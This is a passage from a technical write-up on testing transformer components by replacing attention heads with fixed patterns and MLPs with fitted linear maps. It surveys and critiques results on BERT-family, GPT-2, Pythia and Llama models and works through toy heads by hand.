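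A hand-written attention pattern can easily make the replacement worse than the best constant. Suppose a head puts a third of its attention on the previous token and the rest on a first token whose value vector is nearly zero. A pattern with all its weight on the previous token gives a replacement r = 3a, where a is the head's real output. The replacement is perfectly correlated with the real output, but even excluding the error from its wrong average, its error is Var(a − 3a) = 4 Var(a), four times that of the best constant. Leaving two thirds of the weight on the first token would have avoided the problem.

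To guarantee that the replacement can match any constant, the experimenter can add a free scale α and a free bias b:

õ_i = α Σ_j P_ij n(x_j) W_OV + b

Setting α to zero makes the replacement a constant, so on the prompts used for fitting, the best choice of α and b can't have a higher loss than the optimal constant. Fitting b without α guarantees this only if the pattern can attend solely to something that never changes, such as a shared first token. The bias adds no new component, since Asiaee shows that a constant like this can be folded into the layer's own output bias. The scale is a more substantial change because it affects how strongly the head's weights act, so it is best to report the loss with and without it. If the experimenter also fits the whole matrix by least squares, the result no longer tests the head's own OV map.

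### Linear attention is a different simplification

The name of the test invites confusion with linear attention, a type of layer that drops the softmax and uses the dot products of queries and keys directly as weights. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, define it this way. With W_Q and W_K as before, and leaving out normalisation, the output is

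o_i = Σ_j (x_i W_Q · x_j W_K) x_j W_OV

The weights still depend on the prompt, so the layer can select by content. The output is not linear in the residual stream, because each term multiplies three vectors from the stream. Since the weights no longer sum to 1, a bias on the value vectors would contribute a different amount on each prompt.

von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next observation in sequences generated by simple dynamical systems. They then replaced one softmax attention layer at a time with a linear attention layer, which they had trained to reproduce the original layer's outputs. When the observations had enough dimensions, the replacement worked well for every layer except the first.

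The first layer appears to use almost the same attention pattern on every sequence. Averaged over 2,048 sequences, its attention fell on the current and previous tokens and was near zero elsewhere. Because attention weights can't be negative, the weights elsewhere must have been near zero on almost every sequence, although the split between the two tokens could have varied. A fixed pattern should therefore describe this layer well. Linear attention doesn't, probably because a layer without a softmax can't easily put all its weight on one position regardless of what is there. The opposite holds for later layers, which von Oswald and colleagues argue fit a small linear model to the sequence as it unfolds. This requires weights that depend on the observations, which linear attention can supply but a fixed pattern can't, so passing one test doesn't imply passing the other.

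### Average patterns in pretrained models

Researchers first studied fixed attention by training models with it. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) summarises this work. In 2020, for instance, Raganato and colleagues gave all but one head in each encoder layer of a translation model a fixed positional pattern without reducing translation quality. Such results show how well a network can learn to do without attention patterns that vary with the input. Hassid and colleagues instead asked how much models already trained with ordinary attention rely on such patterns.

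Hassid and colleagues studied BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in a base version with 144 heads and a large version with 384. These models are encoders, so each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. They replaced the attention matrices with their averages and kept the models' weights frozen. For each of six tasks, they then trained a small classifier on the modified models' internal vectors and another on the original models' vectors. Replacing every attention matrix reduced performance by an average of 8% relative to the original models.

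The results for RoBERTa-base show how much the choice of pattern matters. In the table, CoLA tests whether sentences are grammatical, MRPC whether two sentences are paraphrases, and MNLI whether one sentence follows from another. SST-2 tests sentiment, NER involves labelling names, and POS involves labelling parts of speech. The "decaying" pattern puts the most weight on the current token and less on more distant ones.

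| Attention in RoBERTa-base | CoLA | MRPC | SST-2 | MNLI | NER | POS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Average pattern | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Decaying pattern | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Own position only | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| All heads zeroed | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

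The own-position pattern never beat zeroing the heads. The same was true on all six tasks in RoBERTa-large, where the own-position pattern scored 0.72 on MRPC and zeroing scored 0.80. In these tests, an unfitted constant, zero, did at least as well as the heads' own value and output weights with the wrong attention pattern.

The average drop is only 8% partly because a model with no working attention heads still scores well on several tasks, which leaves little to lose. If zeroing counts as 0% and the original model as 100%, the average pattern keeps all of the benefit of attention on POS and about 91% on NER, but only 64% on SST-2, 58% on CoLA and 25% on MNLI. (MRPC is hard to interpret because the scores are so close together.) The fixed pattern loses little or nothing on POS and NER because labelling a word depends largely on its neighbours, which are always at the same relative positions.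 It loses most on MNLI because deciding whether one sentence follows from another requires matching words whose positions vary.

Hassid and colleagues also state that the relative drop never exceeded 20%. That doesn't fit their CoLA scores, since a fall from 0.47 to 0.31 is a relative drop of about a third. The absolute drop is 16 points, and the corresponding drop in RoBERTa-large is 19 points, so the 20% limit may refer to percentage points.

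In almost every case, replacing only half of the heads caused no major drop in performance, and it sometimes improved performance. To choose which half, Hassid and colleagues gave each head a trainable weight that mixed its real attention pattern with its average pattern, then replaced the heads that relied least on the real one. Replacing heads in the reverse order gave the worst results of any order they tried. Better models also lost more performance when all their attention patterns were fixed, which suggests that selection by content contributes to their advantage.

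Two features of the design make the test easier to pass. First, the classifier was retrained after the replacement, so it could adapt to the altered vectors. In a strict replacement test, everything after the head stays frozen. Second, Hassid and colleagues moved the separator token to a fixed position at the end of the input and, for sentence pairs, to another in the middle. About 40% of the average patterns put most of their weight on the separator or on the special token at the start. In ordinary text, the separator's position depends on sentence length, so a head would have to locate it in each input.

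The models did worse at filling in missing words, the task they were trained on. Fixing all the attention in the base models lowered the negative logarithm of perplexity by 1 to 1.5, from around −2. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to specialisation, meaning that models adapt less well to a change when tested on their training task. They cite as evidence ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task and lost only 0.44. But ELECTRA was already much worse at filling in words, at −3.51, so its score had less room to fall. A simpler explanation is that predicting a specific word requires more selection by content than most of the six tasks do.

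Later work studies fixed attention both in trained models and during training. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* examines how much of a trained model's behaviour can be explained by an attention operator averaged over a corpus. It concludes that some aspects of behaviour change relatively little when this operator replaces the model's attention. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) trains models whose queries and keys are computed from random vectors or from one fixed passage of text, so the attention maps are the same for every input while the value weights are learned. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* fixes the attention patterns of selected heads partway through training.

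### Heads that average over the surrounding text

Some heads spread their attention over many tokens, so no single token matters much. Gibson studied six such heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Each of their attention weights is approximately a positional factor multiplied by a factor for the token at the source position, divided by a total that makes the weights sum to 1:

A_ij ≈ p_ij c(x_j) / Σ_k p_ik c(x_k)

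Both factors also depend on the token at position i, so Gibson always put "the" there. The approximation typically puts only about 5% of the attention in a different place from the real pattern. Along any one direction, the resulting error in the head's output is at most the misplaced share of attention multiplied by the difference between the largest and smallest transformed values. If the values range from 0 to 10 and 5% of the attention is misplaced, the output is off by at most 0.5 in that direction.

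Each weight depends on the rest of the prompt through the total in the denominator. For heads with broad attention, this total hardly varies between ordinary texts. If the token factors were independent with variance s², the variance of the total would be s² Σ_k p_ik². With the positional weights spread evenly over 100 tokens, this variance is s²/100, so the typical deviation is a tenth of what it would be for a head that reads one token. Gibson therefore measured the totals on a single calibration text and used them for every other text. With a shared positional factor for all six heads, their combined effect became a weighted sum with one fixed contribution for each word in the vocabulary.

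Gibson used this sum to find neurons in the first MLP layer that respond to the kind of text in the input. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, with "colour" and "London" pushing it one way and "color" and "Texas" the other. Over 1,000 random texts, the median correlation between the approximate and real contributions to such neurons was 0.9485, and the approximation left a median of 14.26% of the variance unexplained. With a fitted scale and bias, a correlation of 0.9485 would leave only about 10% unexplained. The two medians need not come from the same neuron, but the difference suggests that the approximation also gets the scale or average slightly wrong.

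This is weaker than replacing the heads with a fixed pattern, because the weights still depend on the source token, so a head can still give less weight to common words like "of". Gibson removed the competition between tokens, in which a strong match on one token reduces the weight on all the others. The approximation is worst where the totals are unusual. It consistently underestimated the contribution to a religion-related neuron on a passage from the Bible, where the frequency of common words is abnormal. Gibson compared the inputs to neurons, not the model's predictions, so the result doesn't show how much the loss would rise if the sum replaced the heads.

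### Patterns set by hand

A hand-written attention pattern can test a claim about which positions a head needs to attend to. In a LessWrong post, Gould, Ho and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". They had evidence that one head, the second in the tenth layer, turns the day into the following day. But at the final position, this head gave the day an average of only 0.2097 of its attention, and most of the rest went to the marker at the beginning of the text. When they forced all of the head's attention onto the day, the model gave the correct answers higher probabilities than it did when intact, and forcing the attention onto any other position worked less well.

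A plausible explanation for the improvement is that raising the attention weight from 0.2097 to 1 makes the day's contribution almost five times as large without otherwise changing it. The result is good evidence that the OV map, applied to the vector at the day's position, produces something useful for the answer, but poor evidence about how the head selects that position. There were only seven prompts, and the day was in the same place in each.

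In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) used hand-set attention patterns to check an explanation of whole models. Muşat trained three 12-layer transformers, with one head per layer, to follow a chain of pairs. For example, given that A leads to B, B to C and C to D, the model receives A and has to produce B, C and D. The symbols were random vectors with components of variance 1, so always predicting zero would give a mean squared error of about 1. The trained models had an error below 0.01.

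In each model, only four heads carried useful information. Muşat gave the other eight either uniform attention or the own-position pattern, and gave each of the four useful heads a pattern with all its weight on the position predicted by the explanation. With all these replacements together, the error stayed below 0.05. In a larger model with 24 layers, no MLPs and a longer chain, the error rose from 0.031 to 0.045. When Muşat also removed any one of the apparently useful attention paths in the smaller models, the error usually rose to between 0.17 and 0.89.

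The patterns for the idle heads were fixed, but most of those for the useful heads must have varied between sequences. Muşat shuffled the pairs and queries in each sequence, so a pattern that always points to the next link in the chain has to change with that link's position. The experiment therefore confirms where these heads need to attend on each sequence, but not that they can do without selection. A rule or program has to read the sequence to produce such a pattern, so replacing attention with it tests a different hypothesis.

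The exception was the first useful head in each of the three models, which always attends to the previous position. Giving this head uniform attention left the error between 0.05 and 0.1. Muşat concludes that it doesn't contribute directly to the output but enables later heads to attend to their targets. In this experiment, the later heads already had hand-set patterns, so they no longer depended on it. A head can therefore look dispensable because the experimenter has fixed the patterns of the heads that normally depend on it. Testing its importance requires replacing it while the later heads still compute their own attention.

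### Rebuilding the effect of a task vector

One further study concerns the OV map but doesn't replace any heads. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained a vector θ that makes a language model perform a task, such as naming capitals, when they add it to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt. They wanted to know whether θ works through the value and output weights of later heads. To find out, they multiplied θ by the OV map of every head after the point of injection and added the results:

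θ_OV = Σ_h θ W_OV^(h)

They rescaled this sum to the length of θ and injected it into the model at the original place. They also added θ to the final layer, but this made almost no difference.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the rebuilt vector restored much of the accuracy gain that θ had produced. Of seven other models tested, it worked in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B, but not in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B or Llama 3 70B. A similar reconstruction using MLPs recovered far less. When Yang and colleagues instead added each layer's share of the sum at that layer, which is closer to how the heads operate, accuracy was lower than with the single injection. They suggest that the shares were the wrong size because the residual stream's scale differs too much between layers.

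All of the model's heads still computed their attention patterns normally while it processed the rebuilt vector. The sum also counts every head equally, although in the real model a head that gives the last token 1% of its attention passes on much less of θ than one that gives it 90%. The successes suggest that OV maps turn θ into vectors useful for the task, but they can't show that a fixed attention pattern would be enough. A closer test would record each head's pattern on the prompt without θ and keep it fixed after adding θ. If accuracy still improved, θ would not need to change where the heads attend.

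### What a pass or a failure shows

A head passes if linear OV replacement leaves a small gap and the optimal constant leaves a large one. The model then uses information that the head moves, but on these prompts the head doesn't need to select its sources by content. Any explanation in which it searches for a name, a matching token or a particular kind of word is more elaborate than the behaviour requires. As with constant replacement, the conclusion holds only for the prompts tested. If the relevant token is always in the same place, a head that normally searches for it will also pass.

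The replacement can fail because the head needs to select by content or because the experimenter chose a poor pattern. In RoBERTa-base, the own-position pattern scored 0.55 on NER and the average pattern scored 0.89, so a researcher who had tried only the own-position pattern would have greatly overestimated the need for selection.

Fitting the pattern to the task reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Hassid and colleagues trained the fixed patterns together with the classifier. On CoLA, training from the average patterns reached 0.34, slightly above the 0.31 of the untrained averages and well below the original 0.47. Training from the decaying pattern reached only 0.08, although the same patterns were possible from either starting point. Gradient descent therefore failed to find the best pattern when it started from the decaying one, and it may also have failed when it started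 from the averages. The gap between 0.34 and 0.47 suggests a real need for selection but doesn't establish one.

Changing the prompts can give clearer evidence. An experimenter can make two datasets with wording as similar as possible, one where the relevant token is always in the same position and one where its position varies. If a fixed attention pattern aimed at that position works on the first dataset, the OV map is adequate and the pattern is right for those prompts. If the best fixed pattern the experimenter can find fails on the second dataset, while the intact model does equally well on both, the head most likely has to find the token in each prompt.

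## Replacing an MLP with a linear map

An MLP has no value-output path that a fixed attention pattern could turn into a linear map. If n is the normalised residual stream at one position, the MLP's output there is

m = φ(n W_in + b_in) W_out + b_out

where φ is the nonlinear function, such as GeLU. It acts on one number per neuron, and GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer. To get a linear substitute, an experimenter can delete φ and multiply the two matrices, or can set the weights aside and fit a matrix and a bias to the MLP's recorded inputs and outputs.

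### Multiplying the weights together

Deleting φ leaves the affine map

n W_in W_out + b_in W_out + b_out

This map needs no data, but it treats every neuron as fully active for every input. Without φ, a neuron that receives −3 adds −3 times its output weights to the result, whereas in the original MLP it would add almost nothing.

Deleting φ causes a large error even for a neuron that is active half the time. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input y has a standard normal distribution. The best constant substitute for the neuron's output has a mean squared error of 0.34. Deleting φ substitutes y itself, which has an error of 0.50. The best affine substitute, 0.5y + 0.40, has an error of 0.09.

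The factor 0.5 is an instance of a general rule. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the best affine approximation to an MLP whose inputs have a Gaussian distribution. Its matrix is

W_in D W_out

where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the average slope of φ for each neuron. For a ReLU neuron, the average slope is the fraction of inputs on which it is active. Deleting φ sets every slope to 1, so a neuron that is active on a tenth of inputs counts ten times too much.

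W_in D W_out is the closest counterpart to linear OV replacement. It keeps the MLP's weights and fixes how far each neuron is switched on, which is the only part that depends on the input. However, Belrose and Rigg tested their formulas on a handwritten-digit classifier, and a language model's activations may not be Gaussian.

Many recent models, including the Llama family, have gated MLPs, which multiply φ(nW) elementwise by a second linear function of n. Deleting φ leaves a product of two linear functions, which is quadratic, so the weights alone don't give a linear map.

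### Fitting a map to recorded activity

A fitted affine replacement comes from data. The experimenter runs the model on ordinary text, records N inputs n_s and outputs m_s of the MLP, and chooses W and b to minimise

Σ_s ‖m_s − n_s W − b‖² + λ‖W‖²

If the rows of X and Y are the recorded inputs and outputs with their means n̄ and m̄ subtracted, the solution is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY,  b = m̄ − n̄W

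The penalty λ‖W‖² keeps the inverse stable. Layer normalisation forces the coordinates of n, each divided by its learned weight, to have the same sum on every input. The inputs therefore never vary in one direction, and they vary very little in many others. Without a penalty, chance correlations along those directions can produce very large entries in W.

Fitting the linear map by gradient descent instead of solving for it exactly is risky, because slow training can be mistaken for nonlinearity in the MLP. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) used both methods on an early MLP in GPT-2 Small. Gradient descent explained about 25% of the output variance after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution explained 95%.

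Let m̂ be the fitted map's output. With λ = 0, the variance of the recorded outputs splits into two parts:

E‖m − m̄‖² = E‖m̂ − m̄‖² + E‖m − m̂‖²

The left side is the smallest squared error that a constant can achieve. On the right, the affine map captures the first term and misses the second. The usual summary is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the second term to the left side. It has the same form as the share recovered, with squared error in place of loss.

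If W is zero, the map outputs a constant, which can be any constant. The fitted map's squared error on the fitting data therefore can't exceed that of the best constant, even with the penalty, because a zero matrix incurs none. On new text, the fitted map can do worse than the constant. A small sample also makes the fit meaningless, because with no more recorded tokens than input coordinates (768 in GPT-2 Small), an affine map can usually match every output exactly, whatever the MLP computes.

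This guarantee does not apply to the task loss, even on the fitting data. As with the mean, a small squared error need not give a low loss, so the fitted map can give a higher loss than the optimal constant. Only a map fitted to minimise the loss itself would avoid this.

A fitted map is also weaker evidence about the weights than W_in D W_out. In GPT-2 Small it has 590,592 free parameters, and anything in the input that happens to correlate with the output on the recorded text will improve the fit. *ReplaceMe* (2025) replaces a run of transformer blocks with one fitted linear map, and its results depended on the data used for fitting. Models scored higher on benchmarks when the map was fitted to instructions than when it was fitted to plain text, and data from the benchmark task helped further. The same caution applies to transcoders, which are wider, sparser networks trained to imitate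 an MLP.

### A close fit can still be costly

Whipp computed the exact fit for all 12 MLPs in each of three small models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160m and llama-160m. On held-out tokens, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.996 and often changed sharply between neighbouring layers. Whipp then replaced each MLP with its linear map and measured the change in perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss).

| MLP | R² | Median R² of single coordinates | Rise in perplexity |
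|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 52 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 76 |

In layer 1 of GPT-2 Small, the high R² comes almost entirely from one output direction with very large variance. The map predicts a typical coordinate poorly, yet using it barely hurts the model's performance. In Pythia-160m, the map predicts most coordinates well, but performance drops sharply. The worst case is llama-160m, whose perplexity nearly tripled from about 41. In some models, later layers evidently depend on small details of the first MLP's output, and R² doesn't measure this dependence.

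TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, showed the opposite mismatch. In the two layers that Whipp tested, R² was only 0.04 to 0.07, but perplexity rose by just 2.9 to 5.1 from a base of 19.8. A map that explains so little variance is nearly a constant, and a real constant might have done about as well. The modest increase in perplexity is therefore weak evidence of linearity.

### An early comparison of attention and MLPs

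Some years earlier, *Jump to Conclusions* had tested linear replacements for single sublayers in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. It fitted a matrix without a bias to each attention layer, MLP and layer normalisation, using one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. It then replaced all sublayers of one kind from a chosen layer to the end and measured how often the altered model's top prediction was among the intact model's top predictions. Replacing attention did less damage than replacing MLPs or normalisation. From about layer 7 onwards, all three did better than a single matrix that replaced all the remaining layers.

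This ranking doesn't show that attention is the more linear of the two. The fitted attention map can't move information between positions, but *Jump to Conclusions* suggests that most of that movement happens in the early layers. In the larger GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson could replace the late attention layers with constants with almost no drop in performance, so the linear part of the attention maps may have contributed little.

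Deleting layers of the same kind gives a rough check on this, and *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) reports results for both methods on Mistral-7B. The intact model averaged 70.2% on eight reasoning benchmarks. It averaged 68.3% with fitted affine maps in place of 12 attention layers, and 66.5% with 12 attention layers deleted. For 12 whole blocks, each an attention layer plus an MLP, replacement gave 49.4% and deletion gave 37.3%. The comparison is not exact, because the deletion method chose its own layers. But most of the apparent success of linearising attention here could be had by deleting the attention layers, whereas accuracy fell much further under both methods when the MLPs were removed as well.

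### The cost of linear MLPs in GPT-2 and Pythia

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) reports the broadest measurements for MLPs alone. Balogh recorded MLP inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and fitted an affine map to each layer with λ = 0.01. Balogh then replaced one MLP at a time with its map and measured perplexity on other tokens from the same collection.

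| Model | Layers tested | Smallest rise in perplexity | Largest rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% (layer 8) | 12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.38% (layer 5) | 3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% (layer 5) | 117.9% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% (layer 12) | 28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% (layer 6) | 31.7% (layer 2) |
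| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% (layer 10) | 513.2% (layer 0) |

In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLP in any one layer from 2 to 15 degraded performance by between 1.6% and 2.5%. In Pythia-2.8B, the drop was under 4% for layers 7 to 15 and largest for layers at the two ends of the model. Balogh states that every model has middle layers with a drop under 4%, but the figures for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B don't support this, although untested layers may have smaller drops. The paper also describes replacing the first layer's MLP as catastrophic across GPT-2 sizes, but the drop in GPT-2 Large was 1.77%.

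It is unclear why Pythia's MLPs are harder to replace. Balogh points to a difference in layout. GPT-2 runs attention before the MLP in each layer, while Pythia runs them side by side, which might leave its MLPs more to compute. That can't be the whole explanation, because llama-160m also runs attention first, and replacing its early layers was among the most damaging replacements Whipp found. Sample size may add to the gap in the larger models. Pythia-2.8B has 2,560 input coordinates, so 10,000 tokens give fewer than four per coordinate, and under textbook assumptions the error on new text would be about a third higher than that of an ideal fit. For GPT-2 Medium, it would be about a tenth higher.

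None of these figures is reported with how much the loss would rise if a constant replaced the MLP, so they are replacement gaps and not shares recovered. A 1.6% rise in perplexity is a rise of about 0.016 in the loss. If the optimal constant would raise the loss by 0.20, the affine map recovers 92% of the benefit of the MLP's variation. If the constant would raise it by only 0.02, the map recovers 20%, and the layer's variation hardly matters on this text.

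Replacing several MLPs together can also raise perplexity by more than the sum of the small increases from replacing each one alone. When Balogh replaced those in layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium, without any retraining, perplexity rose by 17.9%, about twice that sum. On LAMBADA, a set of passages from fiction, perplexity rose by 36.7%, which suggests that maps fitted to Wikipedia transfer imperfectly to other prose.

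Balogh then fine-tuned the rest of the model around those four linear layers, and perplexity on Wikipedia text fell to 10.2% below the original. Balogh concludes that the nonlinear MLPs had been harmful, but most of the gain must come from the extra training on Wikipedia. With longer training, the linear version reached 13.5% below the original, while Balogh's control, an intact model with the same training budget, reached 14.8%. A version with trained gates that mixed each linear map with the original MLP did better than the control, at 17.3%.

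### A gate that decides when the MLP is needed

Balogh also asked whether a simple rule could predict where the linear map is good enough. For each position, Balogh computed δ, the loss with the linear map minus the loss with the real MLP, and labeled the half of the positions with the lower δ "linear is fine". Balogh then trained a logistic classifier, with one weight per input coordinate and a bias, to predict the label from the MLP's input. The model used the linear map where the classifier predicted "linear is fine" and ran the MLP elsewhere.

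The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random easy position above a random hard one, was between 0.54 and 0.61, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even so, in the GPT-2 models it sent 25% to 56% of positions to the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. A random gate would come close to that. If using the map everywhere raises perplexity by 2%, using it on a random 40% of positions should raise it by about 0.8%.

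The trained gate seems to help. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map replaced the MLP at 35% of positions, and perplexity fell 0.10% below the original model's. Perplexity also fell slightly for 11 of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers. But Balogh reported the best of several gate designs for each layer and tested them on 12,000 tokens, so differences this small could be due to chance.

The token at a position doesn't reliably predict whether the nonlinearity matters there. Balogh listed 221 tokens on which the linear map at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium did noticeably worse than the MLP on average. Of the 149 that appeared in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 were still noticeably worse with the linear map, and 40 were better. Balogh infers that context determines whether the nonlinearity matters. That is plausible, but the classifier results don't establish it, because at layer 23 a classifier given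 only the contextual part of the input scored 0.605 and one given only the token's type scored 0.607.

### What a small average cost can hide

If an affine map passes the test on general text, the model does about as well with it as with the MLP, averaged over that text. This doesn't show how well the map works at the few positions a circuit depends on. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median δ in Balogh's data was 0.003, but the 95th percentile was 0.45. This means the linear map cut the probability of the correct token by more than a third on at least one token in twenty. Those tokens alone add at least 0.0225 to the average loss, which is roughly the whole rise measured for the layer, so gains and losses on the other tokens must nearly cancel.

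The tokens a circuit matters for can be much rarer than one in twenty. Suppose an MLP helps register repeated names, which make up one token in a thousand. If the linear map raises the loss on those names by 1 nat, which cuts the correct token's probability by nearly two thirds, perplexity over the whole text rises by only 0.1%.

Deleting an MLP also affects some tokens much more than others. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) zeroed the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, which raised perplexity by 16.9% overall. Balogh then grouped the tokens by how many of seven usually active neurons were firing. Perplexity rose by 10.1% on tokens where all seven fired and by 43.3% on the 2% of tokens where none did. The same neuron pattern did not appear in GPT-2 Medium or Large, so it is not a general guide to which tokens will be most affected.

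*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes transformers in which one MLP is known to store who wrote each book. Replacing that MLP with one that stored a different set of authors increased the loss on words such as "the" and "of" by only about 3%.

Adding products of inputs is unlikely to fix an affine map that fails on the tokens that matter. Whipp added a small set of such products to each fitted map, which typically raised R² by less than 0.01. Balogh fitted polynomials of up to degree 7 to what the affine map missed on the most nonlinear tokens, and they explained at most 6% of it in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and 26% in layer 11. By contrast, quadratic functions explained over 95% of the output variance on the digit classifier that Belrose and Rigg studied, so the difficulty seems to come from what language models learn rather than from MLPs in general.

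To test a circuit claim, the experimenter should therefore fit the map on broad text, then measure the loss on the circuit's own prompts, at the positions where the MLP supposedly acts, and compare it with the loss from the optimal constant. If the map fails there, fitting a second map on similar prompts can show whether the first was merely wrong for this kind of text. The second map must be tested on templates left out of its fit, because a map with half a million parameters can overfit a narrow set of prompts.

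## What the two results together say about a head, and what to try when both fail

Running both tests on the same head gives one of four combinations of pass and fail. Four imaginary heads, simple enough to work out by hand, show what each combination can mean.

### Four heads worked by hand

Every prompt has a fixed first token followed by positions 1 and 2, which hold independent values of +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first token holds 0 unless stated otherwise. The OV map has a gain of 1, so a head outputs the value it reads, or a weighted average if it reads several. The score, used in place of the loss, is the average squared difference between the head's real output and the replacement's output. A score of 0.2 or less counts as a pass.

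Head A always reads the first token, which holds 0.8 here, so it outputs 0.8 on every prompt. The best constant therefore has an error of 0, and so does a fixed attention pattern aimed at the first token. Zeroing the head gives an error of 0.8², or 0.64.

Head B always attends to position 2. Its output is +1 as often as −1, so the best constant is 0, which has an error of 1. A fixed attention pattern on position 2 has an error of 0.

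Head C reads whichever position carries a flag, which is at position 1 on half the prompts and position 2 on the other half. The flag affects only where the head attends, not the value it reads there. The best constant again has an error of 1. The head's average pattern splits attention equally between the two positions, so the linear replacement outputs the average of their values. This is exact when the values agree and misses by 1 when they disagree, which gives an error of 0.5. No other fixed pattern does better. A pattern that attends only to position 2 has an error of 1, because on a quarter of prompts the flag is at position 1 and the values disagree, so the replacement misses by 2. But if the flag is at position 2 on every test prompt, the same pattern has an error of 0.

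Head D attends to position 2 on the 10% of prompts that contain a trigger, and to the first token on the rest. Its output is +1 or −1 on the triggered prompts and 0 on the others. The best constant is 0, with a mean squared error of 0.1. The average pattern puts a tenth of its weight on position 2, so it misses by 0.9 on the triggered prompts and by 0.1 on the rest, for an error of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. A pattern that always copies position 2 is right on the triggered prompts but misses by 1 on the rest, for an error of 0.9.

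### The four combinations

| Best constant | Linear OV replacement | Example (errors in the same order) | What the result permits | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Head A (0 and 0) | On these prompts, a bias can do the head's job | The model doesn't need the head's output |
| Fails | Passes | Head B (1 and 0) | The head supplies varying information, and its sources can stay fixed on these prompts | The head never selects its sources by content |
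| Fails | Fails | Head C (1 and 0.5) | The head supplies varying information that none of the patterns tried can reproduce, so it probably selects its sources | The researcher's own account of how it selects them is correct |
| Passes | Fails | Head D, always copying position 2 (0.1 and 0.9) | A bias is enough on average, and the pattern tried is wrong | The head only ever adds a bias |

When a head passes both tests, the linear OV replacement result adds little to the constant replacement result. A researcher who ran only linear OV replacement on head A might wrongly report that the head carries information about the prompt.

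Head D also passes both tests if the experimenter uses its average pattern, with errors of 0.1 and 0.09. The average error therefore can't distinguish a head that always does the same thing from one that occasionally does something else. Measuring the error separately on the triggered prompts reveals the difference. On those prompts, a constant has an error of 1 and copying position 2 has an error of 0, as for head B. An experimenter who doesn't know the trigger can rank the prompts by the constant's error and read those with the highest error.

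When the flag never moves, head C gives the same results as head B, so a constant that fails and a fixed pattern that passes don't show that the head is unable to select. On the mixed prompts, head C selects its source every time, yet the share recovered by the average pattern, measured by squared error, is 1 − 0.5/1, or 0.5. The average pattern recovers half only because the two values agree on half of the prompts, where it makes no difference which one the head reads. A share of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the head selects only half the time.

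For head D, always copying position 2 gives a share recovered of 1 − 0.9/0.1, or −8. A strongly negative share usually means that the replacement adds information where the real head adds none, so it reflects the pattern more than the head.

### Real heads that resemble A, B and D

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) classified heads by where they attend, on average, from the position where the model makes its prediction. Between 35% and 63% of heads, depending on the model, counted as resting on the first token, while only 100 of 1,088 showed the typical attention pattern of an induction head. The 35–63% range is not an estimate of how many heads a constant could replace, because average attention doesn't distinguish head A from head D, which puts 90% of its attention on the first token but still does useful work on some prompts.

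*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* provides evidence for real heads like B. Halfway through training a 124-million-parameter model, the researchers picked the quarter of its heads whose attention patterns varied least between inputs. They fixed these heads to their average patterns in one version of the model and deleted them in another. After further training on the same amount of text, the version with fixed patterns had the lower perplexity, only 0.77% above that of a model with ordinary attention. The deleted heads' neighbours could learn to supply any missing constant during the extra training, so the fixed version's advantage probably came from information that varied with the text.

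This is weaker evidence than a replacement test on a finished model. Fixing randomly chosen heads instead, with the same number in each layer, nearly doubled the rise in perplexity. The heads with stable patterns tended to spread their attention widely, and put 19.0% of it on the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 40.7% for other heads in the same layers. This is partly an effect of the selection method, since small weights spread over many tokens can't produce large squared differences. Even so, among heads with similarly broad attention in the same layer, fixing those with more variable patterns tended to hurt performance more.

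A head with a stable pattern isn't necessarily the best one to delete. When the researchers instead deleted the heads that had the least influence on the loss, the model did better than the one with fixed patterns. A head like B can have a perfectly stable pattern and still supply information the model needs.

### How accurate a selection rule has to be

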